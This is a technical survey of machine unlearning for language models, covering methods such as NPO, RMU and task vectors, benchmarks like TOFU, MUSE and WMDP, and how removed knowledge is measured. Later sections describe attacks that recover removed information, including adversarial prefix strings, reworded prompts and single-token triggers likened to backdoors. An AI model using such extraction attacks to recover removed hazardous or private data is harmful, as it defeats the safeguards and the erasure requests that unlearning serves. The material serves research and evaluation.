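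The gradient takes three steps to work out:

1. The gradient of ln(1 + r^b) is ∇(r^b) / (1 + r^b).
2. Since r^b = e^(b ln r), its gradient is ∇(r^b) = b · r^b · ∇ ln r.
3. The original model doesn't change, so p₀ is a constant and ∇ ln r = ∇ ln p.

Putting these together, the two factors of b cancel:

∇L_NPO = W · ∇ ln p, where W = 2r^b / (1 + r^b)

The factor ∇ ln p is the gradient of gradient ascent. NPO only multiplies it by W.

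NPO shrinks its step on each example as the model forgets that example. With b = 0.1, training starts at r = 1, so W = 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. When ln r has fallen to −20, r^b is e^(−2), or about 0.135, and W is about 0.24. At ln r = −50, W is about 0.013. A larger b shrinks the step sooner, and as b approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the parameters under NPO drift from their starting point in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so NPO delays the collapse but doesn't rule it out. In practice, W also slows the updates somewhat less than its value suggests, because most developers train with Adam-type optimisers. These divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so if all the gradients shrink together, the steps shrink less.

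Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test on TOFU to compare the unlearned model's answers with those of the retrained reference. When the model had to forget 20 of the 200 authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed the test and kept most of the model's usefulness. With a heavier retain weight, it passed even when the model had to forget 180.

Increasing the retain weight also unexpectedly improved forgetting, up to a point, after which forgetting got worse again. One proposed explanation is that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact, and the retrained reference model also gives well-formed answers with the wrong facts in them.

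NPO's weakness is that it often forgets too little. Wang and colleagues found that the weight W tends to be larger for examples whose removal does little harm to other knowledge, but many of these also contribute little to the forgetting. In some cases W was large for examples whose removal did a lot of damage. Computing the weight separately for each token reduced both problems.

Their results also show that the choice of method depends on the aim. After ten authors had been unlearned, weighted gradient ascent had removed more of the text than NPO and left the model more useful, but NPO came closer to the retrained reference. Wang and colleagues preferred weighted ascent because they wanted to erase as much as possible. Someone who defines unlearning as matching the retrained reference would have to choose NPO.

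### SimNPO and AltPO

In NPO, ln r is a sum over all the tokens in an answer, so W depends on the answer's length. If ln r is −20 for a 20-token answer, each token is on average about 37% as likely as it was before unlearning. In a 200-token answer with the same ln r, each token is still about 90% as likely. NPO scales down the updates for both answers by the same factor, although the model has hardly begun to forget the long one.

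SimNPO corrects for length and does without the original model. In its simplest form, with an adjustable margin left out, its loss is

L_SimNPO = (2/b) · ln(1 + q^b), with q = p^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and q is the geometric mean of their probabilities. The gradient is that of gradient ascent times 2q^b / (n(1 + q^b)). The brake therefore depends on how well the model predicts the text now, and no longer on how far the probability has fallen. Text that the original model had barely memorised gets a weak push from the start.

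Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, compared NPO and SimNPO using a net score, which is the percentage of forget-set knowledge the model lost, as judged by another AI model, minus the percentage of retain-set knowledge it lost. On TOFU with 20 authors, SimNPO scored 62.8 and NPO scored 43.0. On RWKU, which tests whether models can forget real public figures, SimNPO scored only 22.1 and NPO only 8.5.

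Both methods tell the model what not to write and leave open what it should write instead. AltPO, short for alternate preference optimisation, fills that gap. A language model writes a plausible but different answer to each forget-set question, and this substitute becomes the preferred answer in DPO:

L_AltPO = −(1/b) · ln σ(b ln r_s − b ln r)

Here r_s is the ratio for the substitute and r the ratio for the true answer. (Published versions may differ by a constant factor.) The gradient is

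∇L_AltPO = V · (∇ ln p − ∇ ln p_s), where V = r^b / (r^b + r_s^b)

so each step makes the true answer less likely and the substitute more likely, and V falls from one half towards zero as the substitute pulls ahead.

Training on new answers alone, without the negative half, may achieve nothing. When Wang and colleagues tested this, their measure of how much forget-set text a model still held rose from 0.77 to 0.84. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to answer "I don't know" begin to say it about common knowledge, and Lu and colleagues point out that a refusal reveals who asked to have their data removed.

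AltPO's substitute answers avoid that giveaway, but they are false. This does no harm when the questions are about an invented author, but if they were about a real patient, the model would learn to state a made-up diagnosis with more confidence than a retrained model that was guessing. Using several different substitutes per question would spread the model's guesses across them.

### Representation Misdirection

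The methods so far all change the probability of particular text. But a developer who wants to remove a whole field of knowledge can't list every sentence that might express it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

Before training, RMU draws a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and scales it to length one. This direction, u, stays fixed. Let h(t) be a chosen layer's activations for token t, and h₀(t) the same activations in the original model. The two losses are

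L_F = mean of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget text

L_R = mean of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of the retain text

where c is a constant that sets how large the new activations should be. On hazardous text, the chosen layer learns to put out the same large, meaningless signal whatever the words are. On other text it has to carry on as before. Only that layer and the two before it change, which saves memory.

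Li and colleagues used biology papers and computer-security documents as the forget text and Wikipedia articles as the retain text. After unlearning, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP's biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on its security questions. Guessing would score 25% on either set. Zephyr's MMLU score dropped by only one point, to 57.1%. A larger model, Yi-34B, fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on biology and lost two points on MMLU. LLMU, which is built on gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 59.5%, while its score in a test of conversation fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

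RMU also damaged some related knowledge, which the overall MMLU score doesn't show. The model's score in college biology changed little, but its scores in introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The retain loss used Wikipedia articles, which contain little about where harmless virology ends and dangerous virology begins, so it could not teach the model that boundary. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts from the same fields, but RMU worked better without them, because those texts taught the model some of the hazardous material again. The researchers didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, since they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

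In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain that scrambled activations lead to wrong or nonsensical answers because they lower the later layers' confidence in every next token. RMU also commonly fails when activations are already larger than c, because the forgetting loss then doesn't converge. This is more likely in the middle and late layers, where activations tend to be larger. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets c according to the size of the activations and works in most layers. Wang and colleagues also found RMU very sensitive to the choice of layer and of c.

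According to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), a single token from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can also be enough to make an RMU model misbehave. For example, a biology student who happens to use such a word may get nonsense back. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model.

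RMU does not bring the model close to the retrained reference, which would never have read the hazardous papers. The reference would answer questions about them fluently but often wrongly, and its activations would look ordinary. Li and colleagues wanted a model that would be useless to an attacker, and by that standard the low test scores count in RMU's favour.

### Subtracting a task vector

A developer can also do the subtraction directly on the parameters. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set, so that it learns the unwanted material even better, and record how each parameter changed. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call this list of changes a task vector:

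τ = w_fine-tuned − w_original

The unlearned model is

w_new = w_original − a·τ

where a is a scale that the developer picks by trial. The second step needs no training at all.

In the one-parameter example, fine-tuning for one step on A moves the guess from 1.1 to 1.99, so τ is 0.89. Subtracting it gives 0.21, the same as one step of gradient ascent. The two methods give different results with more steps. However long the developer fine-tunes on A, the guess can't go above 10, so τ can't exceed 8.9, and with a = 1 the subtraction can't take the guess below −7.8. That guess is still badly wrong, but gradient ascent can lower the guess without limit.

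In a real model, τ contains more than the unwanted content. A copy fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns informal English, and subtracting τ removes some of both. Lizzo and Heck describe two remedies. Ethos splits the task vector into components and subtracts only the harmful ones. UNLEARN estimates which parameter directions two similar tasks share and leaves those unchanged. Both assume that harmful and useful knowledge lie in different directions, which is least likely for closely related subjects.

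When a client left, Kuo and colleagues subtracted the change that the client's data had caused. A task vector only estimates what the data did in the original training, because it comes from a new training run on a finished model.

### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing replaces one fact with another. Many editors treat a weight matrix M inside the model as a kind of lookup table. A list of numbers k stands for the subject, say "the capital of France", and the product Mk stands for what the model recalls about it. To make the matrix return a new value v, the simplest edit is

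M_new = M + (v − Mk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the edited matrix by k gives exactly v. For any other input k′, the output changes by (v − Mk) times kᵀk′/(kᵀk), which measures how much k′ overlaps with k. Practical editing methods refine the formula with statistics from ordinary text, so that the outputs for common inputs change less.

The overlap between k and k′ explains both of the usual failures. If a user asks for the same fact in words that produce a very different k′, the edit has little effect and the model gives the old answer. If an unrelated subject's k′ overlaps with k, the edit changes facts about that subject too. A model edited to name another city as the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital and that it is in Paris.

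An editor also has to supply v, but someone who wants a fact removed often has nothing to replace it with. Qiu and colleagues see this as the main difference between editing and unlearning, since editing has a definite new state to reach. Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for what remains of the old association. A reliable new answer may be all the developer needs when a fact is out of date, but if the fact is a home address, the model must not reveal the old one in reply to a different question.

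### Leaving the parameters alone

Prompt-based methods change only the model's input, so a developer can use them when the model's parameters are inaccessible or when the developer doesn't want to change them.

In-context unlearning (ICUL) is meant for classifiers built on a language model, for instance one that labels reviews as positive or negative. The developer puts the example to be forgotten at the start of the prompt with its label reversed, adds several other examples with their correct labels, and then asks the real question. In symbols, the model answers from

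p(y | (x_F, reversed label), (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m), x)

instead of p(y | x). The reversed label is there to offset the extra confidence that the model gained from training on x_F, and the correct examples keep up its general accuracy.

SPUL, or soft prompting for unlearning, learns the prompt. It puts a short list of trainable vectors, s, in front of the user's words in place of readable text, and adjusts only those vectors:

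minimise over s: L_F(s) + λ_R · L_R(s) + λ_K · KL(s)

The forgetting term pushes predictions on the forget set towards replacement labels, the retain term pushes predictions on the retain set towards the true labels, and the KL term keeps predictions close to the original model's. This is the usual forget-retain objective with the parameters frozen.

Both methods can only suppress what the model learned, because they add a prompt and leave the parameters unchanged. Anyone who can run the model without that prompt has access to the original model. ICUL also requires the developer to keep the data they are supposed to delete and feed it to the model with every query. It works by reversing labels, which has no obvious equivalent when the goal is to stop a model from reproducing a novel.

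Other methods change the model's output. Lizzo and Heck describe one that trains an assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtracts the assistant's scores for each possible next token from the main model's. It preserves other knowledge well in tests, but the developer has to run the second model for as long as the product is in use.

### Two approaches from 2026

Take the sentence "Her father was a radiologist". Only the last word gives anything away, yet most of the methods above push against all five. Yüce and colleagues give every token in the forget set a weight z between 0 and 1:

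J = Σ L_R(t) over the retain tokens + Σ z_t · L_F(t) over the forget tokens

Earlier methods took each token's weight from a second model, a parser, labels written by a language model, or how confidently the model predicts the token. Yüce and colleagues learn the weights during unlearning, using a small scorer that computes z_t = σ(v·h_t) from the model's activations h_t, where v is a list of trainable numbers. Training alternates between the model and the scorer. When the model learns to avoid a common word like "was", the retain loss trains it to use the word again, but it can keep avoiding "radiologist" with little increase in that loss. The scorer then shifts its weight to the tokens that stay forgotten. A preset budget stops it from marking every token or none.

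The forgetting loss also stops pushing a token's probability p down once p falls to e^(−1/β), because the loss is based on p^β · ln p, which is lowest at that point. This limit is about 0.37 when β = 1 and about 0.007 when β = 0.2.

On TOFU with 20 authors, the method had a net score of 91.7, ahead of RMU at 85.9 and gradient difference at 22.4. On real public figures, it scored 58.7, ahead of the next best method, weighted gradient ascent, at 51.9. But it also removed almost 23% of the information the model was supposed to retain about other public figures.

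Yüce and colleagues used a smaller model to separate the effect of the token labels from that of the loss. With the correct labels, plain gradient ascent scored only 39.5, while the loss with a floor scored 86.2. So knowing which words to forget helps little unless the loss also has a floor. The learned weights, without labels, scored 78.1. Yüce and colleagues ran each final test only once, and the gains were smaller when the forget set was very small.

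Attention smoothing, from Zare Zade and colleagues, gives the model a blurred version of itself to imitate. A language model decides how much to draw on each earlier token by a mechanism called attention:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / (τ√d)) · V

The products QKᵀ score how relevant each earlier token is, d is a fixed size, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and V holds the content to be mixed. Here τ is a temperature, unrelated to task vectors, and equals 1 in ordinary models. Two tokens with scaled scores of 3 and 1 then get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. At τ = 2 the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, so the model draws less selectively on earlier tokens.

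Zare Zade and colleagues found that a higher temperature makes words that carry facts much harder for a model to predict, but affects words like "is" and "the" far less. They freeze a copy of the model at a higher temperature and train the working model, at the normal temperature, to match the copy's predictions on the forget set. A retain loss protects everything else. Because the target is a fixed set of probabilities, the loss can't grow without limit as it does in gradient ascent.

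After unlearning 20 authors, the model scored 74 for usefulness (originally 76) and 79 for forgetting. NPO with the same retain loss scored 57 for usefulness and 73 for forgetting. If the temperature is too low, the facts survive, and if it is too high, the copy produces gibberish, which the working model then learns. The copy also still has the forgotten facts in its parameters and only has trouble using them, so training a model to imitate it gives no assurance that the facts are gone.

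Rankings like these deserve some caution, since each new method outperforms earlier ones in the paper that proposes it. Wang and colleagues found NPO better than RMU in most of their tests. Yüce and colleagues found RMU far better on TOFU after tuning every method thoroughly, and concluded that earlier comparisons had often underestimated the older methods.

### What each method changes and needs

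| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Parameters, with no stopping point | Forget set |
| Gradient difference | Parameters, with a counterweight | Forget set, retain sample |
| NPO | Parameters, in steps that shrink as forgetting proceeds | Forget set, original model's probabilities, usually a retain sample |
| SimNPO | Parameters, with a brake adjusted for length | Forget set, usually a retain sample |
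| AltPO | Parameters, replacing one answer with another | Forget-set questions and answers, substitute answers, original model's probabilities, usually a retain sample |
| RMU | Parameters of three layers | Text from the unwanted field, general text, copy of the original model |
| Task vector | Parameters, by one subtraction | Forget set, some test data to choose the scale |
| Fact editing | One or a few weight matrices | The fact, its replacement, usually statistics from general text |
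| ICUL | The prompt | Forget-set examples and correct examples at every query |
| SPUL | Learned vectors in front of the prompt | Forget set, retain sample, access to the model's gradients |
| Learned token weights | Parameters, mainly through tokens that carry the facts | Forget set, retain sample |
| Attention smoothing | Parameters | Forget set, retain sample, copy of the original model |

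## How is forgetting measured?

A test of unlearning can check whether a model behaves like the retrained reference, or whether it fails to give the answer it was supposed to forget. The two kinds of test can give opposite results, even though a model that never saw the data usually can't answer questions about it.

TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, includes a question about the genre in which Carmen Montenegro writes. The correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Many benchmarks score answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. One version gives the fraction of the correct answer's words that belong to this sequence. A model retrained without the Montenegro data has still learned from the other authors how such answers are phrased, so it might write the same sentence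 with "Romance" at the end. That answer shares eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, although the fact is wrong. A collapsed model that writes only "running running running" scores zero. If a lower score is taken to mean better forgetting, the collapsed model ranks first, even though its score is 0.8 away from that of the retrained model, which is the reference.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the same effect in *MUSE*. They fine-tuned a model on news articles, some of which it would later have to forget. Before unlearning, the model scored 63.9 out of 100 on questions about those articles, while a model retrained without them scored 33.1. Without a retain loss, gradient ascent and NPO both reduced the score to zero. Gradient ascent with a retain loss reduced it to 31.0, much closer to the retrained model's score. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) likewise reports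 that, on TOFU, methods scoring far below the retrained model mostly produced nonsense.

A low score doesn't guarantee that the fact is gone. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the example of a question about which language a fictional author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the full correct answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's reply still contained the word "English".

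Researchers often use only the answer score because they have no reference to compare with. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, says the field lacks a unified standard for evaluation. A benchmark can provide a reference with little compute by teaching a model something new in a short fine-tuning run, which researchers can easily repeat without the forget set. TOFU and MUSE have such a retrained reference, but WMDP and RWKU do not, because they test knowledge that models learned in their original training.

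### Two hundred invented authors

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) wanted facts that no model had been trained on, so they had GPT-4 invent 200 fictional authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In a first trial with a simple prompt, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and most of their book titles contained words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" or "whispers". The researchers therefore fixed details such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' professions in advance, and took words for the titles from real books.

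They then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, which raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score on these questions from 0.36 to 0.98. The model scored 0.36 before it was trained on any information about these people, so that much of the score comes from phrasing. The forget set contains the questions about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). For each size, the retrained reference is the same starting model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

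TOFU's main measure, the truth ratio, compares how likely the model finds wrong answers and the right one:

T = [mean of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/n)] / P(right answer, reworded | question)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in each answer, so each term is an average probability per token. GPT-4 generated five wrong answers for each question, in the same form as the right one. The right answer is reworded because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. If the reworded right answer has a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones average 0.15, T is 0.25 and the model still gives the right answer a higher probability. If all the answers are equally likely, T is 1.

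Since even a retrained model can guess some answers more easily than others, Maini and colleagues collect the truth ratios for the whole forget set from both the unlearned model and the reference, and compare the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value x, let C_u(x) be the fraction of the unlearned model's truth ratios that are at most x, and C_r(x) the same fraction for the reference. The test finds the widest gap between them:

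gap = max over x of |C_u(x) − C_r(x)|

Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as wide as the one observed if both collections came from the same distribution. By convention, a value above 0.05 is a pass. Maini and colleagues got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they compared a model trained on all 200 authors with the reference for 20 authors.

A high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference, and a smaller test misses more differences. With 40 questions (2 authors), a gap has to reach about 0.3 before the p-value drops below 0.05, whereas with 400 questions (20 authors), about 0.1 is enough. A model with a gap of 0.2 would therefore pass the smaller test and fail the larger one. The test also pools the questions, so a model that remembers some facts too well and avoids others too strongly might still match the reference overall. Cho, Hwang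 and colleagues, in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, add that forget quality depends heavily on which reworded answers the benchmark uses. They prefer to measure how closely the unlearned model as a whole works like the reference.

A second score, model utility, measures how much ability the model retains. It uses three sets of questions, increasingly distant from the forget set: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Each set yields a probability, a ROUGE score and a rescaled truth ratio, and model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers. A single low number reduces the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary mean. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48.

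Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, and none did well on both scores. When Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors, forget quality never rose above 0.01. With more authors to forget, some versions reached a high forget quality, but they were unusable by then. In one run with gradient difference, the model lost knowledge of the other invented authors fastest and of real authors more slowly. It kept most of its general knowledge, so a benchmark that checked only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

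### Can anyone tell that the data was there?

MUSE has two forget sets of real text. One is BBC articles published after the release of the model under test, and the other is the Harry Potter novels, with pages from a fan website as the retain set. MUSE has six criteria for unlearning. Someone who asks for removal wants the model to stop reproducing the text, to stop answering questions about it, and to give no sign that it was ever trained on it. The developer wants the model to keep its other abilities and to handle large forget sets and successive requests.

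Testing for signs of training requires membership inference. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its basic form. A coin toss decides whether to pick an example from the training data or a new one from the same source, and an attacker who has the model must guess which it is. Models usually predict text they have trained on better than new text, so a low loss suggests that the example was in the training data.

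Lee and colleagues apply this to texts from the forget set and to holdout texts, which come from the same source but which the model has never seen. For each text, they look only at the tokens that the model found least likely. They then calculate the AUC, which here is the probability that a random forget-set text looks less familiar to the model than a random holdout text. An AUC of 0.5 means that the attacker can do no better than guess. The privacy-leakage score compares the AUC with that of the retrained reference:

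leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) / AUC of reference

On the news articles, the reference had an AUC of 0.47. The original model had a leakage score of −99.8%, so almost every article in the forget set looked more familiar to it than the new ones. NPO with the ordinary retain loss scored +105.8%, an AUC of about 0.97. Almost every forgotten article looked less familiar to the model than an article it had never seen, which an attacker could use to work out what the developer had removed. With a KL retain term instead, NPO scored −95.8%, so it had hidden almost nothing.

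Only plain gradient ascent came close to the reference, at 5.2%. But the model it produced answered no questions about the retained articles, on which the original model had scored 55.2. The low leakage score probably reflects this collapse, since the training texts can't be identified from a model's probabilities if it rates all text about equally unlikely. Lee and colleagues also found that models lost more of the ability they were meant to keep as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and as they processed four removal requests in succession.

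Wang, Li and colleagues doubt that membership inference suits approximate unlearning, because it gives a yes-or-no answer while approximate unlearning can remove an example's influence to any degree. Versions that need less computing also misclassify easy examples as training data, because a model can predict an easy example well without having been trained on it. Unlearning then appears to have failed when it has not. More accurate versions train new models for every example tested, which can take more computing than the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid. Wang, Li and colleagues instead score the unlearned model's response to each example by where it falls between the responses of the original model and a model never trained on that example. A score of 1 means the example's influence is intact, and 0 means it is gone.

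### Benchmarks without a reference

WMDP has 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Researchers use MMLU alongside it to measure the ability a model retains. Nobody knows what a model retrained without the hazardous texts would score, but Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, did not need that score to show that they had reduced a capability.

In RWKU, a model must forget 200 famous people, and the developer receives their names but no list of training documents. The *Dataset Card for Real-World Knowledge Unlearning Benchmark (RWKU)* lists 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial ones, which are designed to trick the model into revealing what it knows. RWKU measures retained ability with questions about closely related subjects and tests of reasoning and truthfulness. Its harder questions make it a more demanding test of suppression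 than most, but Yoon and colleagues point out that without a reference it can't show that a model has unlearned anything in their narrow sense. They also find that several later papers use TOFU without its reference and check only that the model no longer gives the right answer.

### Testing the measures themselves

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested which measures distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that don't. They trained 30 models on facts about 20 of the fictional writers in TOFU, presented in varied forms such as biographies and reworded questions, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A measure's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a random model from the first group a higher knowledge score than a random model from the second. A perfect measure scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

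The truth ratio did best at 0.95, and three of the four membership-inference scores reached 0.92 or 0.93. ROUGE scored only 0.79, and the probability of a reworded right answer 0.71. Dorna and colleagues then checked whether each measure's results held after roughly 400 unlearned models underwent further training and compression. The membership-inference scores did badly on this test, and extraction strength had the best overall result. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. A model that needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.7.

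All these figures come from one benchmark and a model with only one billion parameters. Dorna and colleagues also changed the truth ratio, dividing the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong answers' probabilities. The earlier example with T = 0.25 becomes 0.8 under this formula. Their ratio rises the more a model knows, while TOFU's original falls, so anyone comparing truth ratios from two papers has to check which formula each one used.

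Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU by the harmonic mean of three scores, for forgetting, privacy and retained ability. SimNPO came first with 0.53, followed by RMU with 0.52, while NPO scored 0.15 and gradient difference 0.009. The retrained reference scored only 0.58 because its forgetting score was 0.31, compared with 0.97 for gradient difference. The forgetting score keeps rising as a model's knowledge falls below the reference's, so in principle a method could outscore the model it is supposed to match. The privacy score penalizes models that move too far from the reference, which is why gradient difference scored so low overall. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

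### Small changes to the questions

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known criticism of these benchmarks, surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested unlearning with one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. Real users don't separate their questions this way, so the researchers combined the two kinds.

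One test on TOFU used questions about two authors at once, one from the forget set and one from the retain set. The retrained reference model made up an answer about the first author and answered correctly about the second. A model trained to refuse questions about the forget set refused to answer about either author. ECO, which classifies each question and scrambles those it assigns to the forget set, did not scramble the combined question, and the model named both authors. Gradient ascent gave much the same answers about retained authors whether or not the question also mentioned a forgotten one, although its answers were worse to begin with.

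One test of WMDP unlearning replaced a wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts used for unlearning. The right answer was still among the options, and the original model generally did slightly better than before. The model unlearned with RMU scored about 28 points lower, close to guessing.

Thaker and colleagues also nearly solved TOFU with a keyword filter, which replaces the answer with an apology if the question or answer contains the full name of any author in the forget set. The filter blocked every question about the forgotten authors in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% in the largest, without blocking any about the others, even though the underlying model had forgotten nothing. As Thaker and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed apology doesn't match the retrained reference, so this is a weakness of the answer score more than of forget quality.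 The weakness still matters for papers that leave out the reference.

In another case, a method appeared to succeed because of how the test was set up. The classifier in an early version of ECO perfectly separated hazardous WMDP questions from harmless MMLU ones. The testing software puts a line naming the subject before each question, and the names of the harmless subjects often include "college". When Thaker and colleagues removed that line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

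The benchmarks' creators had warned against relying on them too heavily. Li and colleagues wrote that testing on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, and Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that tested only on WMDP. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna and colleagues, three of whom also created TOFU, accept the criticism that current benchmarks are weak measures and say that the division into forget and retain sets itself needs more scrutiny. They now test models on reworded questions, because TOFU had reused its training questions. They also added membership-inference tests, with newly generated fictional authors as a holdout set. Rewording makes it harder for a model to pass by avoiding particular sentences, but it doesn't address questions that mix forgotten and retained subjects. Dorna and colleagues mention Thaker and colleagues' work as a possible later addition.

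### Tests that supply the answers

Benchmarks can also make unlearning look worse than it is. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that some tests meant to extract forgotten information from a model instead put that information into it. Three of these researchers helped create TOFU, so they are partly criticizing their own work.

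Researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each fictitious author in the TOFU benchmark and trained Phi-1.5, which predates the benchmark, on some of the questions. Its accuracy also rose on the other questions, although the authors are supposed to be unrelated. One likely reason is that GPT-4 chose each author's name to fit a birthplace, so a model can learn to guess one from the other. Whatever the cause, training an unlearned model on retained authors can improve its answers about forgotten authors even if it had truly forgotten them.

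Feng and colleagues make a similar point about an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens to put before every question. With this string, an unlearned model answered nearly 55% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. There are just under 1,300 of these, and each answer is one of four letters, or two bits of information, so the correct answers amount to about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

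A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain the answers to a test. To check whether a string can carry knowledge in practice, researchers trained a copy of a small model on the test questions, used that copy to search for a string, and gave the string to the original model. The original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

This shows that such a string can help a model that has unlearned nothing, but it doesn't show that the earlier attack worked that way. That attack used fewer than ten questions to find its string, and it had no model trained on the test that could supply the other answers.

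Feng and colleagues' evidence on answer formats is harder to dismiss. In one test, the attack scored 53.9% when they looked at which letter the model preferred, but 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. Depending on the format, a researcher could report that the knowledge was still there or almost gone. Qiu and colleagues describe a similar problem with languages, where unlearning in one doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

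Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information an attack could add, and report results for several answer formats side by side. *OpenUnlearning*, which came out the same month, partly addresses the problem of attacks adding information. Dorna and colleagues train both the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the forget set, then compare how quickly each improves. Patterns shared between authors would help both models, so faster recovery by the unlearned model is better evidence than recovery alone that some of the information remained.

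### Auditing a guarantee

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, go back to the formal definition of approximate unlearning, in which ε limits how far an observer can distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one. A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower one. Suppose a developer either trains on an example and unlearns it or never uses it, with equal probability. If δ is zero, an observer can guess which happened with a success rate of at most

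e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

An auditor who can reliably guess right 90% of the time has shown that ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. Proving a much larger ε this way would take an impractical number of trials, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues have the auditor guess about many examples at once.

In the main experiment on methods that carry no proof, 4,500 photographs were set aside. In each run, an image classifier was trained on half of them along with the retain set, and that half was then unlearned. The auditor picked 1,500 photographs that had probably been in the training data and 1,500 that probably hadn't. With 95% confidence, ε was at least 79.5 for gradient ascent and 81.5 for continuing to train on the retain set. An ε of 10 already allows one outcome to be 22,000 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, so these methods are far from providing a useful guarantee.

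The worst result, 142.5, came from a method that uses a Newton step and added noise. Its proof covers only convex losses, and the classifier's loss isn't convex. Two methods whose proofs cover networks like this classifier passed the audit, with lower bounds close to zero for strict guarantees.

A low bound doesn't prove that a method works, though. Gradient ascent, which comes with no guarantee, had a bound of only 0.17 on a small model that predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. One of the certified methods had a bound of about zero even when the researchers set its permitted ε to 100,000. Either the method forgets far better than its proof guarantees, or the auditor misses a great deal. On simpler problems with convex losses, the bounds were closer to the certified values but generally stayed well below them.

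Auditing each unproven method took 60 rounds of training and unlearning, and every model was small. Maini and colleagues had considered a similar approach for TOFU, based on a 2023 competition whose guidelines called for more than 500 copies of each model. They decided it would take too much computation for language models, and instead used a single statistical comparison with one retrained reference model.

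## Does the removed information come back?

Benchmarks mostly test a model with plain questions. Someone who wants the removed information can reword the question, and anyone who has the parameters can also train the model further. In many experiments, these methods bring the information back. Sometimes it returns even when a company compresses the model to save memory.

### Asking in other words

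*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared six unlearning methods on one three-billion-parameter model. The model first learned TOFU's 200 invented authors and then had to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO reached a forget quality above 0.91 every time, while RMU scored between 0.47 and 0.77. SPUL and ICUL, which change only the prompt, fell almost to zero when the model had to forget 20 authors, so the researchers left them out of the next test.

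That test covered two forgotten authors. The researchers asked each model 40 questions, using eight kinds of reworded prompt, and a second model revised the prompts that failed. A third model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Answers that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
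| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

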